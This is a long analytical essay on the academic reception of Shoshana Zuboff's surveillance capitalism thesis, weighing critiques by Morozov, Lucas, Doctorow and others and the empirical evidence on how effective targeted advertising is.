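# Academic reception and criticisms of Shoshana Zuboff's surveillance capitalism thesis

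## Zuboff's thesis and how it was received

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economic order in which companies claim human experience as free raw material, turn it into data about behavior, and profit from predicting and shaping what people do. Zuboff, a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that Google worked out this way of making money in the early 2000s, that Facebook took it further, and that it has since spread far beyond the internet industry. Her 2019 book reached a very large audience. Academic reviewers were more divided and disagreed about different parts of the argument.

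Zuboff made her name with *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a study of computers at work that drew on five years of observation and interviews in paper mills. She argued that computers automate tasks and also "informate", her word for producing a running record of the work, and that people then struggle over who may learn from that record. *The Support Economy* (2002), written with James Maxmin, was a more hopeful book about how companies might use digital technology to serve individual customers. Zuboff returned to the earlier question, now applied to a whole society, in *Big other* (2015), which introduced surveillance capitalism to academic readers, and then in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). For the 2019 book, she interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies and studied patents, earnings calls, speeches and company policies. She condensed the argument the same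 year in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) and took it up again in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), where she blames the rise of surveillance capitalism on a US democracy that "stood down".

### The five claims

The thesis comes down to five claims, each of which leans on the ones before it.

1. Firms take more data about people's behavior than they need to provide or improve their services. Zuboff calls the excess *behavioral surplus*.
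2. They turn this surplus into *prediction products*, forecasts of what people will do, and sell them to business customers, chiefly advertisers. She calls the places where this trade happens *behavioral futures markets*.
3. Competition over accuracy pushes firms from watching behavior to steering it, since the surest way to predict an action is to help bring it about. *Economies of action* is her term for making predictions more reliable in this way.
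4. Google found this logic around 2001–2002, and it became the dominant form of information capitalism.
5. It creates *instrumentarian power*, which works by recording and steering behavior through digital devices, without violence, and which threatens personal autonomy and democracy.

A single search illustrates the first three. Suppose someone types "running shoes for bad knees" into Google. The company has to process those words to answer, but its servers also record the query and what the person does next, such as which result they click. In Google's earliest days, Zuboff writes, the company treated these logs as waste. Then it learned to use them to improve search. If many people skip the first result and pick the fourth, for example, the engine can move the fourth one up. Zuboff calls this the *behavioral value reinvestment cycle*, because all the value from users' behavior goes back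 to them as better search, with nothing left over to sell.

A record becomes surplus when Google also uses it for advertisers, so the distinction depends partly on use. The same log entry can improve a ranking and help place an advertisement. The line is hard to draw in practice, because a company can always describe a more relevant advertisement as an improvement to its service. Other cases are clearer. Zuboff's 2015 article recounts how German authorities found that some of the cars photographing streets for Google Street View also carried scanners that collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. Photographing a street does not require the contents of household internet traffic. Google later paid $7 million to settle a case brought by 38 US states.

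Google's logs became profitable because of the way it charged for advertisements. After the dot-com crash, its investors wanted revenue. Nicholas Carr (2019) explains in *Thieves of Experience* that the company began to auction advertisements against search terms and to charge only when a user clicked. Its expected income from showing an advertisement is therefore the price per click multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose a shoe shop pays $2 per click and has a 1% chance of getting one, while a physiotherapist pays $1 and has a 3% chance. Showing the shoe shop's advertisement is worth two cents to Google, and showing the physiotherapist's is worth three. Google does better with the lower bidder, but only if it can tell the two probabilities apart. It uses the record of past behavior to do this, and even a small gain in accuracy is worth a lot over millions of searches.

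The prediction here is an estimate used inside the auction. The physiotherapist pays for a click that the prediction about the runner helped to produce, but never receives the prediction itself. So when Zuboff says that Google sells predictions, she is interpreting what advertisers buy. On her reading, the runner is the source of the raw material, not the customer or, as the saying about free services has it, the product.

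Zuboff's third claim is that the demand for better forecasts eventually leads firms to intervene in people's behavior. Better forecasts first require more data, a pressure she calls the *extraction imperative*. They then require more kinds of data, from the street and the home as well as the screen, and from voices, faces and moods. She calls the demand for ever more reliable forecasts the *prediction imperative*. In one of her examples of intervention, a phone shows a BUY button just as a runner's endorphins rise at the end of a run. If the runner buys, the button has helped make the forecast come true. Zuboff sorts such interventions into *tuning* (cues that people barely notice), *herding* (control over someone's surroundings, as when a lender remotely shuts off a car whose owner has missed a payment) and *conditioning* (rewards that reinforce chosen behavior). Together they make up what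 she calls the *means of behavioral modification*.

Zuboff's evidence that companies steer people's behavior varies in strength. Facebook ran experiments on whether emotions spread through its news feed, and businesses paid to have players of the game Pokémon Go led to their doors. Much of the rest is people in the industry describing their own work. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that you can make people do things with this technology, "even if it's just five percent of people". Five percent may be worth a good deal to a drugstore, but it is far short of the "guaranteed outcomes" that an analyst at the research firm Gartner forecast, a remark to which Zuboff gives considerable weight.

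Zuboff supports her claim that Google's discovery changed capitalism with revenue figures and a historical parallel. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. This growth shows that the advertising business succeeded, but not how much of the success came from behavioral data rather than the ad auction or an increase in searches. The parallel comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that market society rests on three fictions, in which human life becomes labor, nature becomes land and exchange becomes money. Zuboff adds a fourth, in which human experience becomes behavioral data. She compares Google's role in surveillance capitalism to General Motors' role in managerial capitalism. In 2015 she described surveillance capitalism as still competing for dominance online. By 2019 she described it as reaching every economic sector, citing smart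 speakers, thermostats, car dashboards and insurance policies.

Zuboff calls the political result of surveillance capitalism *instrumentarian power*. She contrasts it with totalitarianism, whose regimes used violence and sought to possess people's souls. Surveillance capitalists, she argues, do not care what people believe as long as they behave as forecast. She traces this indifference to the behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner, with whom she had argued as a graduate student at Harvard, and calls the network of devices through which the power works *Big Other*. She thinks this power endangers democracy for two further reasons. Companies have taken over people's *decision rights*, the power to choose what to disclose or keep secret, so privacy has become concentrated in fewer hands rather than simply shrinking. And companies that earn their money from advertisers no longer depend on the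 public as workers and customers, as Ford did when it paid five dollars a day. She argues that the *division of learning*, a concept from her 1988 book, now runs between firms that know a great deal about everyone and a public that knows little about the firms. Zuboff therefore concludes that breaking up the largest companies would only produce more surveillance capitalists.

### The acclaim

*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* reached a wider audience than most books by professors. Within a year it was available in 17 languages, according to a review by Mannov, Andersen and de Godoy (2020). By April 2021, Jansen and Pooley had counted 63 scholarly, journalistic and essayistic reviews in their dataset *Reviews of Shoshana Zuboff, The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2021). Barack Obama named it one of his favorite books of 2019.

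Carr, a writer on technology and culture, was one of Zuboff's most prominent admirers. He accepted almost all of her history of Google and agreed that privacy and monopoly are secondary to the larger threat to freedom. The *Los Angeles Review of Books*, which published his review, summarizes his verdict on the book as "original and brilliant" despite its imperfections. Zuboff's website also quotes praise from the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Paul Starr and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. These endorsements are selected, but they come from serious scholars in several disciplines.

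The German publisher Axel Springer gave Zuboff its annual award in 2019. Springer was not neutral, since its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, had attacked Google's power in an open letter in 2014 and Zuboff had written a supportive reply in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Union's data protection supervisor, called her a prophet. In *Digital powers*, Mikkel Flyverbom reports that Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, had drawn on the book. He names no law or decision based on it, so it is safest to say only that the book gave regulators a vocabulary.

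### The critical reviews

Scholars of surveillance had the most reason to feel overlooked, since surveillance studies, the field that examines how states, employers and companies watch people, dates at least to the 1980s. Kirstie Ball, one of its leading figures, found "very few surprises" in the book, though she valued it as a wake-up call for educated business readers. David Murakami Wood and Torin Monahan, from the same field, thought Zuboff had paid too little attention to how digital platforms work and relate to their users.

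In political economy, Rob Lucas's *The Surveillance Business* singled Zuboff out for the scale of her contribution to public debate. The dispute in this field is over her treatment of capitalism. Evgeny Morozov, her best-known critic, objected that she says too little about it, and *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society, doubted that surveillance capitalism was a new form of it.

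Legal scholars disagreed about Zuboff's thesis. Pasquale praised her originality and looked to her for reforms, while others complained of hyperbole. Amy Kapczynski of Yale thought Zuboff had overstated how far platforms can predict and control their users. The writer Cory Doctorow shares that doubt, as does *The Economist*, whose Schumpeter column suggested that the book's biggest shortcoming was taking Silicon Valley's genius too seriously.

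Ella Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, gives the most careful assessment of Zuboff's thesis among management scholars. She calls the history of Google and Facebook "immensely useful" and came away convinced that the companies need more regulation, but she could not follow the argument's step from prediction to behavior modification. She asks who the producer and the customer are, and whether a firm that changes what people do is selling a forecast of their original behavior or of their altered behavior. She found figurative language where she wanted an explanation of how the technology works. She also wanted fieldwork like that in Zuboff's 1988 book. Technology companies do not let researchers in as the paper mills did, so Zuboff had to rely on product announcements and press reports, which tend to exaggerate what the products can do.

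William Morgan, in a 2019 review for *Media Theory*, took the opposite view of the same chapters. He thought the account of behavior modification was the best thing in the book, and that critics had missed it because they were arguing about the title. He saw the corporate sources as a strength because they record how engineers and executives understand what they are building. Both reviewers can be right. A company's statements about its product are good evidence of what it wants to do, and Morgan reads the book largely for that. They are much weaker evidence of how the product affects people, which Hafermalz wanted to know and claim 3 requires.

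Flyverbom, who works in organization studies, admired how Zuboff joins economics to politics but thought she had left out the users. He pointed out that most people take up these services willingly and that many who say they worry about privacy do little to protect it. Mannov and her colleagues, writing for science and technology studies, objected that Zuboff says little about how she did her research, cites almost none of the recent critical work on computing, and writes mainly about the United States. They called the book "quasi-scholarly" but credited her with making surveillance capitalism an everyday topic, and urged others in their field to join the discussion she had started.

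### How scholars use the term now

The best count of the academic literature is in *Mapping the literature on surveillance capitalism* (Pizzul and colleagues, 2025), which found 486 publications with the phrase in their title, abstract or keywords. It searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in December 2023. Zuboff's 2015 article was the most cited, with 1,413 citations. The next, a study of activists and surveillance by Lina Dencik and colleagues, had 174. A 2014 article by John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney, who arguably coined the phrase, had 85. Neither database includes Zuboff's 2019 book, so the figures understate her lead.

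Theoretical papers outnumbered all other kinds combined, and the gap was widening. Pizzul and colleagues were also surprised to find "value" missing from the common keywords, given that the theory is about how companies extract economic value from data. *An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism* (2025), a study of web tracking, attributes the shortage of evidence to corporate secrecy and adds that the concept is hard to measure. The second explanation seems stronger, because there is plenty of research on web trackers and ad blockers, as the same study notes, and most of it doesn't use Zuboff's framework. Her book opens with eight definitions of surveillance capitalism, ranging from an economic order to a "coup from above", and a researcher with tracking data would struggle to say which of them the data bears on.

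Many recent authors use the term more loosely. In *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism* (2026), a study of social media platforms, it covers practices that use people's data for profit through engagement, attention and targeted advertising. A reader could accept that definition and reject everything Zuboff says about steering and instrumentarian power. A Harvard Kennedy School paper instead broadens the term to mean a geopolitical system that trade rules and powerful states maintain. The citation counts are therefore a much better measure of how widely the term has spread than of how many scholars accept all five claims.

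## Is it new, and is it a new kind of capitalism?

Critics who say surveillance capitalism isn't new may mean that someone else named it first, that other scholars had already described the practices, or that the economic order is just capitalism. They have a good case on the name and a fairly good one on the practices. The third objection matters most, because it challenges Zuboff's claim that Google's discovery became the dominant form of information capitalism.

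### Who named it

John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney published "Surveillance Capitalism" in the July–August 2014 issue of *Monthly Review*, an American socialist magazine. In a note to readers in the June 2018 issue (Volume 70, Number 2), its editors complained that Zuboff had taken up the term in 2015 "without attribution". Zuboff says she named the idea in 2007, but a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview with her about the book says she coined the term in 2014. In *Surveillance Capitalism* (2021), the business historian Lipartito credits Foster and McChesney but notes that Vincent Mosco also used the phrase in 2014, in a book on cloud computing.

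The 2007 date may be right, since people often have a phrase in mind for years before they publish it. But it is a little hard to square with Rob Lucas's account in New Left Review. Lucas writes that Zuboff traveled to Silicon Valley in 2008 still hoping to find leaders who understood what was wrong with American business, and was disgusted to find them preoccupied with advertising money. Either way, priority normally goes to whoever publishes first, so Foster and McChesney have the better claim.

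Foster and McChesney also meant something different by the term than Zuboff did. *Surveillance Capitalism* starts from the idea that large corporations generate more economic surplus than they can profitably invest. Marketing and military spending absorbed much of this surplus after the Second World War, and finance did the same after the 1970s. All three need information about people. Lenders, for example, want to know who will repay, and advertisers want to know who might buy. On this view, surveillance grew out of a problem capitalism already had. Foster and McChesney still came close to Zuboff's conclusion when they called surveillance of the population the major means of generating wealth on the internet.

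Zuboff defines surveillance capitalism more narrowly than Foster and McChesney did in their earlier article. The editors of Monthly Review think her definition cuts surveillance off from class and from the rest of the economy. But her narrower focus also let her explain how a company makes money from a search query, which the earlier article does not do in any detail. Although she probably should have cited Foster and McChesney in a footnote, the theory is her own.

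### What earlier scholars had described

Kirstie Ball, reviewing the book in *Surveillance & Society*, the main journal of surveillance studies, wrote that scholars in her field had spent twenty years studying the phenomena Zuboff describes. In a passage that Morgan quotes, she said the book was "not a work of surveillance scholarship at all".

If anything, twenty years is an underestimate. The Australian information systems scholar Roger Clarke coined the word "dataveillance" in 1986 for the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor people's actions and communications, although he notes on his *Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page* that the *Oxford English Dictionary* has since found two earlier uses. In *Information technology and dataveillance*, Clarke (1988) argued that dataveillance was already replacing conventional surveillance. He distinguished personal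 dataveillance, which follows someone who has attracted suspicion or interest, from mass dataveillance, which searches the records of a whole group to find such people. IEEE's *Dataveillance* explains that nobody has to watch anyone directly, because people leave traces whenever they use a system, and combining the traces is cheap. About a decade later, Clarke wrote that these data trails give public and private bodies a basis for exercising power over individuals.

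Oscar Gandy's *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) dealt more fully with commerce. Gandy, a communication scholar, described how organizations use records to identify people, classify them and assess their worth or risk. The organizations then treat people according to these assessments, so someone rated poorly may never learn of an offer that a neighbor receives. Foster and McChesney describe one company that worked this way, the data broker Acxiom. By 2014 it held some 1,500 data points on each of more than 200 million Americans. It placed each person in one of seventy "lifestyle clusters" and sold access to the results to banks, insurers, retailers and carmakers.

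Scholars had also asked why organizations want so much data. *How the Marriage of Management and Computing Intensifies the Struggle*, an essay that draws on studies from 1983 to 1991, criticized most research on computers and privacy for focusing on a particular law or kind of system and leaving this question out. The practices are much older than the research. Lipartito points out that Americans were condemning credit reporting as spying by the mid-nineteenth century, and that marketing departments have studied customers and used the results in sales for more than a century.

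Behavioral records, commercial sorting and the power that comes with them were all familiar before Google existed. Zuboff does not really claim otherwise. Zygmuntowski's *Surveil and Control* quotes her calling Google "the first to conduct the entire commercial surveillance symphony", which implies that the separate practices already existed. Combining them gave Google a fast feedback loop that Acxiom lacked. Acxiom sold information to clients, who acted on it elsewhere and might learn weeks later whether it had helped. Google records the search, estimates the chance of a click, shows the advertisement, sees what the person does and corrects its next estimate, all within its own systems. Morozov objects that cyberneticians were discussing such feedback loops in the 1940s, but Google went much further by building one of the world's most profitable businesses on one.

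Morgan reads the book as a diagnosis of how digital technology and capitalism meet in everyday behavior, rather than as an attempt to define a historical period, which would set much of this dispute aside. This generous reading fits the chapters on behavior modification but not the book as a whole, because Zuboff says which company began the period and in roughly what year.

### Morozov's case against a new order

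Evgeny Morozov's essay *Capitalism's New Clothes*, published in *The Baffler* in February 2019, remains the most thorough attack on the idea that surveillance capitalism is a new economic order. cristobalrn (2021), in *Capitalism's new clothes*, summarizes it section by section in Spanish. Morozov traces Zuboff's method to the business historian Alfred Chandler, her colleague at Harvard. Chandler explained the rise of large, professionally managed corporations as the right adaptation to nineteenth-century technology. His critics replied that the corporations had sought profit and power, and that any efficiency was a result. Morozov thinks Zuboff inherited both Chandler's method and his neglect of these motives.

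Morozov finds a modest thesis and a strong one in Zuboff's book. The modest thesis is that companies such as Google and Facebook compete for data and harm users' autonomy as a side effect. Morozov says we learn little from this about how durable or important surveillance capitalism is, or how it affects capitalism as a whole. The strong thesis is that surveillance capitalism has become the leading form of capitalism, and that its imperatives of gathering data and modifying behavior now override the older ones. This claim needs a great deal of proof, and Morozov says Zuboff offers only a tautology: surveillance capitalists do what they do because the imperatives of surveillance capitalism require it.

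The charge of tautology is unfair to Zuboff's account of Google, because the ad auction explains why the company wants more data. The charge is much harder to answer outside advertising. A thermostat maker or a hospital has no such auction, so Zuboff needs to identify another motive, and saying that it follows the prediction imperative only names the behavior without explaining it.

In Morozov's own account, technology companies, like all companies, need to secure long-term profits. They do so by growing faster than their competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political influence. Some also collect data and modify behavior where that helps.

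Morozov tests Zuboff's distinction on Amazon's Kindle. Amazon uses data from the device to recommend books, which Zuboff would call service improvement, and to show advertisements, which she would call surveillance capitalism. Amazon therefore fits both categories, with the same device and customers. Morozov sees no puzzle in this, because both uses help Amazon gain market share and profit.

Morozov's other main case is Uber, which did not depend on advertising and lost billions of dollars a year while investors such as SoftBank kept putting money in. He doubts that they were paying for data. He thinks they were betting that Uber would beat its rivals and make money later, and that it collected data when this served that end. He also cites the "ghost cars" in Uber's app, which did not exist, as an example of a practice aimed at profit. This example helps his argument less than he thinks,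 because a fake car can still persuade someone to wait for a ride, which looks a lot like the steering of behavior that Zuboff describes.

Morozov's explanation covers more cases but explains less about each. The pursuit of profit also explains steel mills and supermarkets, so it cannot tell us why Google came to want a record of everyone's searches. Zuboff does not deny that companies still compete and seek profit. She holds that surveillance capitalism adds its own laws to the old ones, and that the means of production now serve the means of behavioral modification. Morozov replies that Google cannot target anyone without its index of the web and the engineers who maintain it, which are means of production in the ordinary sense.

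The useful cases for comparing Zuboff's theory with Morozov's are those in which more surveillance and more profit conflict, and Zygmuntowski gives one. In 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which reduced the sharing of users' data with outside companies, and Apple's own search advertising business then grew dramatically. Apple made more money with less surveillance overall by tightening its control over what other companies could do on its phones. Morozov's theory easily explains this, but Zuboff's has difficulty, partly because she had presented Apple as the company that might have led a better kind of capitalism.

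Morozov also thinks the theory focuses on the wrong people. If the central wrong is what companies do with users' data, the conditions of warehouse workers and Google's free use of material on other people's websites look like side issues. This is a fair criticism of the book's priorities, but it has less bearing on whether Zuboff is right about Google.

### One click, two uses

Lucas, who admires the book's ambition more than Morozov does, criticizes the concept of behavioral surplus. The word "surplus" comes from political economy, where it refers to a quantity. In Marx's account, a worker might produce the value of her wages in four hours and then work another four for her employer. Those last four hours are the surplus, and they don't overlap with the first four.

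A company can use the same data both to improve its service and to predict behaviour. When the runner with bad knees clicks on a search result, Google can use that click to improve its rankings and to revise its estimate of how likely the runner is to click on a physiotherapist's advertisement. Improving the search results does not use up the click, so there is no remainder to call a surplus. Lucas concludes that Zuboff describes two uses of data as if they were two amounts.

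Zuboff could reply that surplus means data put to commercial use. But Lucas points out that she also finds behavioral surplus in China's social credit system, which aims at social control rather than sales. Alternatively, she could define surplus as data that a company would never have collected just to run its service. This would include the household Wi-Fi traffic that Google's Street View cars picked up, but it would exclude Google's early search logs, where her history starts, because Google needed them anyway. The second definition is still better because regulators could check whether data met it, though her theory would then cover much less.

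Zuboff's critics disagree about what should replace her concept. Zygmuntowski argues that people produce data through their own activity, so the surplus comes from unpaid labor. He gives the example of parents who turn on a light to take a better picture of their child. Lucas thinks this repeats Zuboff's mistake, because both views treat value as a substance that flows from people into a company's files. He calls the idea that posting on Facebook must be productive labor "muddled".

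### Who pays for the advertisements

Lucas has another reason to doubt that surveillance capitalism could drive the whole economy. When he wrote, Google and Facebook earned almost all their revenue from advertising, which they sold largely to other companies. For a shoe company, advertising is a cost. It may win customers, but many of them would otherwise have bought from a competitor that also advertises. Google's income therefore depends on how much profit companies in other industries make and how much of it they will spend on advertising, so Google cannot outgrow those companies however thoroughly it transforms advertising.

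This argument is strong on size but weaker on influence, because an industry can change how others behave while taking only a modest share of their revenue. Foster and McChesney, who share much of Lucas's political vocabulary, also give advertising a larger role than he does. They argue that it keeps the economy going by persuading people to spend when they might have saved, and they cite broad estimates that put US marketing at about $1 trillion a year by 2005–2007. If they are right, advertising is a cost to each company but supports demand for all of them.

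Zuboff's best reply is that surveillance capitalism no longer depends on advertising. In the interview *#SurveillanceCapitalism*, she told Olaf Bruns that it had spread to insurance, cars, finance, health and education, and to virtually every product with "smart" in its name. An insurer that uses driving data to price policies earns premiums rather than advertising revenue, so Lucas's argument does not apply to it. But insurers were pricing risk long before the internet, and a car company that collects data still makes most of its money from cars. To show that these industries have joined a new economic order, Zuboff would need to show how much of their profit comes from predicting or steering behavior, rather than how many of their products collect data.

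### Where Zuboff sees the break

Zuboff gave her fullest account of the break with earlier capitalism in an interview while she was still writing the book, before it was reviewed. She credited the economic historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki and the communication scholar Sue Curry Jansen, both writing in the 1980s, with seeing early on that the structure of capitalism was shifting. The shift they saw must therefore have begun before Google. Zuboff can accept this if information capitalism came first and surveillance capitalism later took it over. Google's discovery would then be a turn within a longer change, which is easier to defend than a break comparable to the rise of the modern corporation.

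Zuboff also sees continuity. She told The Progressive Post that capitalism has always grown by bringing things from outside the market into it, and that surveillance capitalism follows this pattern. A review published by LSE (2019) objects that she is inconsistent in saying that surveillance capitalism has predecessors and is also unprecedented. But the two claims are compatible. Enclosing common land and recording people's moods could both be ways of turning something into a commodity, and the second could still be new. The parallel does not establish Zuboff's further claim that the old rules no longer govern what companies do.

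In the same early interview, Zuboff allowed that surveillance capitalism might turn out to be an evolutionary dead end. This concedes little, because her history of capitalism gives her reason to expect it to fail. Lipartito shows that this history rests on an idea she shares with the sociologist Émile Durkheim, that societies adapt to the needs of their members. In her version, people increasingly need to live as individuals, so a kind of capitalism that works against this need is an aberration. But a business that harms its users can last a very long time if it is profitable, and Lipartito objects that Zuboff never identifies what would make the economy correct itself.

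By 2022 Zuboff was describing surveillance capitalism as an institutional order in competition with democracy, which alone has the authority to abolish it. This gives her a different way to argue that it is new, because a system can be a new form of power even if its companies want what companies have always wanted. Morozov's essay is about what drives companies, so it is a much weaker objection to this version of the thesis.

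### AI companies as a test

Both sides' claims can be tested against the AI industry. If the demand for behavioral surplus governs digital capitalism, the big new technology companies should make their money mainly by predicting and steering people's behavior for paying customers. If the pursuit of profit governs it, they should move away from advertising whenever something else is more profitable. According to cristobalrn, Morozov said in 2019 that his theory could easily accommodate a shift from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI. By 2022 Zygmuntowski thought the move to cloud computing was already visible at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He expected it to reduce interest in surveillance and increase dependence on a few suppliers.

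OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses mainly on subscriptions and on fees for the use of their models. They hold very revealing records, since people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search box. But a company that uses such records only to improve a product its users pay for is following what Zuboff calls the behavioral value reinvestment cycle, which she places outside surveillance capitalism. So by her own definition, much of the new industry is outside the order she says has become dominant. Google and Meta, however, still earn most of their money from advertising, which helps pay for their work on AI.

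AI companies' subscription revenue counts against Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism is dominant, but not against Morozov's explanation that companies pursue profit. If they turned to advertising, he could say that they were still pursuing profit. Because his explanation fits either case, it gives little help in predicting what a company will do with its users' conversations.

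## How well prediction and targeted advertising work

Zuboff's theory depends on prediction working well, and many of her critics respond that online advertising has little effect. The argument often conflates three claims: that personal data make advertising more profitable, that advertising changes what people do, and that companies can steer behavior with near certainty. Economies of action would become the kind of power Zuboff fears only if the third claim were true, or if companies were at least making steady progress toward that level of control.

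Zuboff's own claims vary in strength. In *Caveat Usor*, a chapter she wrote after her 2019 book, she states that surveillance capitalists "sell certainty", then in the next sentence softens this to guaranteed outcomes "or at least the ever-improving approximation to such guarantees". Elsewhere she describes advertisers as making low-risk bets. She does not appear to have directly answered the doubts about effectiveness, and the chapter treats the "practical success" of the companies' experiments as settled.

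### Doctorow and the sales pitch

Cory Doctorow published *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* in August 2020 as a book-length reply to Zuboff. He shares her alarm about the technology companies but thinks she has believed their marketing claims. Companies that sell advertising have an incentive to tell customers that it is irresistible. In a summary on Boing Boing (2020), Doctorow rejects the idea that big data gave the industry a "mind-control ray" for selling fidget spinners, and that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then hijacked the ray to make people racist.

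Doctorow thinks the companies' power comes from monopoly. People will believe a wrong answer from the dominant search engine because that is where they look things up, and the company doesn't need a psychological profile of them for this to happen. When an industry shrinks to four or five firms, they can easily agree on the policies they want and pay to get them. Apple alone decides which apps run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected users' privacy from the state.

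Whether breaking up the largest companies would help depends on where their power comes from. Zuboff's objection to a breakup is serious if each of the smaller companies could still steer its users, but a breakup would remove much of the power if it comes from dominance.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) replied the next day in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, writing, "I think it's both." He credited Zuboff with showing what makes surveillance capitalism incompatible with a free society, and Doctorow with showing the damage that monopolies do.

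The history of online advertising supports Schneier's view. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who spent about a year talking to people in the business, tells part of it in his London Review of Books essay *Cookies, Pixels and Fingerprints*. The advertising firm DoubleClick, founded in 1996, put its own cookies (small identifying files) in the browsers of people who visited its clients' websites. Each new client let DoubleClick track the same people across more websites, which improved its targeting and attracted more clients. Google bought the firm in 2007. In this case, surveillance and monopoly reinforced each other. By 2022 Zuboff herself was writing about the companies' "oligopolistic control" of digital information.

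### How little an advertisement has to do

Lucas argues in New Left Review that certainty about consumers' behavior would be self-defeating even if companies could achieve it, because consumers have finite incomes. If someone has $200 to spend this month, Google can't guarantee that $200 to both a shoe company and a coat company. Every certain sale leaves less for other advertisers to compete for. Lucas concludes that a platform should predict behavior just well enough for several companies to pay to pursue the same customers, and that seeking any further accuracy would be "throwing money in a hole".

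This is a good argument against total control of the consumer economy. It is weaker against control over particular choices, because a platform could still charge one company a very high price for a near-certain sale. Lucas's logic does extend to elections, though, since nobody can promise the same vote to two candidates.

An advertisement can be profitable even if it gives the advertiser little control over people's behavior. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people see an advertisement for a lamp, and 120 of them buy it. Among 100,000 similar people who don't see it, 100 buy the lamp. The advertisement's *incremental effect*, the difference it makes, is 20 sales. At $30 profit a sale, those bring in $600. If the advertisement cost $400, the company gains $200, although the advertisement changed the behavior of only 0.02% of the people who saw it. If it cost $700, the company would lose $100,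 even though the advertisement influenced the same number of people.

Counting every buyer who saw the advertisement would mean attributing all 120 sales, or $3,600 in profit, to it. A platform could raise that count without persuading any more people, by getting better at predicting who had already decided to buy a lamp and showing them the advertisement.

The true effect is also hard to measure. In groups of this size, sales commonly vary by ten or so through chance alone, so a gap of 20 could easily be luck. The lamp company would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. MacKenzie quotes Randall Lewis and David Reiley, two economists at technology companies, comparing the task to looking for a very small needle in a very large haystack.

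### Facebook's experiments on its users

Zuboff relies heavily on two experiments that Facebook ran on its own users. The better known, published in 2014, tested whether emotions spread through the news feed. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* (2014) recounts how the researchers reduced the positive or negative posts that users saw and then looked at what those users posted. The experiment covered 689,003 people for one week in 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

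Zuboff takes Facebook's experiment as proof that the company can change people's emotions without their knowing. The experiment supports her claim that Facebook can influence users, because it assigned them to groups at random. But counting words is a crude way to measure feelings, and a change of one word in a thousand is far too small to show control over users' emotions.

The other experiment involved 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 US midterm elections. Most saw a notice encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they already had. Their turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher than that of people who saw no notice. Zuboff calls this subliminal, although the notice was in plain view at the top of the page. But she is right to take it seriously, because the researchers estimated that it led to about 340,000 extra votes, including those of users' friends.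 A company that showed such a notice only to one party's supporters could swing a close election.

Neither experiment's messages were selected by predicting how each user would respond. The experiments therefore show that Facebook can influence people slightly, but not that behavioral surplus strengthens that influence.

For evidence, Zuboff turns to leaked company documents. One, which an Australian newspaper reported in 2017, described how Facebook could tell when young people felt "stressed" or "useless" and needed a confidence boost. Another advertised a "loyalty prediction" service, which identified customers who might be about to switch brands so that advertisers could intervene. Facebook denied targeting people by their emotions, and a former product manager accused it of lying. But the documents do not compare the people Facebook targeted with similar people it did not target, so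 they don't show whether the targeting worked.

### What advertisers get for their money

The most famous evidence that companies waste money on online advertising comes from large field experiments that Blake, Nosko and Tadelis ran while working at eBay and describe in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. In 2012 eBay was paying search engines to show its advertisements to people who searched for "eBay". These advertisements seemed to work very well, since many people clicked on them and then bought something.

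The economists first stopped these advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, MSN, and kept them running on Google for comparison. They report in their 2015 supplement that clicks from MSN to eBay fell by 5.6%. Most of the drop was seasonal, and after adjusting for that, the loss was about half a percent. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on the advertisement clicked on the ordinary search result below it instead.

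They then turned off eBay's other Google search advertisements in randomly chosen metropolitan areas. New and infrequent customers bought less without the advertisements, so the influence claim held for them. But eBay spent most of the money on reaching frequent customers, who bought just as much without the advertisements. On average eBay lost money on the advertising, which according to MacKenzie cost it $50 million a year.

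The eBay experiments give Zuboff's critics only limited support. eBay was already a household name, and an unknown shop can't count on people searching for it. The advertisements also depended mainly on what someone had just typed, so the experiments are weak evidence about the value of tracking people across the web. They are more useful as a warning about how advertising is judged, because a large, sophisticated company had spent heavily on advertising that looked effective until someone turned it off. MacKenzie adds that two researchers looked for signs of similar tests at other big advertisers and found none, perhaps because nobody wanted to discover that they had wasted the budget.

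The best evidence for the profit claim comes from a much larger experiment at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It concerns *off-site data*, which Meta receives about what people do elsewhere. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute, you buy a pair of shoes on another website, and your neighbor may then see an advertisement for the same shoes if Facebook's algorithm classifies the two of you as similar.

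Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, studied more than 70,000 advertisers. They withheld advertisements from randomly chosen users to measure how many purchases the advertisements caused. For a small share of each campaign's traffic, they also had Meta's system use its own records to target people likely to click, instead of using data from other websites to target people likely to buy. The median cost of gaining a customer who would not otherwise have bought was $38.16 with off-site data. Without it, the cost would rise 31% to $49.93, assuming the median loss of effectiveness.

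For every $1,000 it spends, then, a typical advertiser gains about 26 customers with off-site purchase data and 20 without it. Those six extra customers are worth a lot across Meta's whole business. They also measure the effect of behavioral surplus in its clearest form, since Facebook doesn't need to know what people buy elsewhere to show them their friends' photographs. But about three quarters of the effect remains without the off-site data. Meta still knew a great deal about its users from their activity on its own sites, so the remainder doesn't show what advertising would achieve with no personal data at all.

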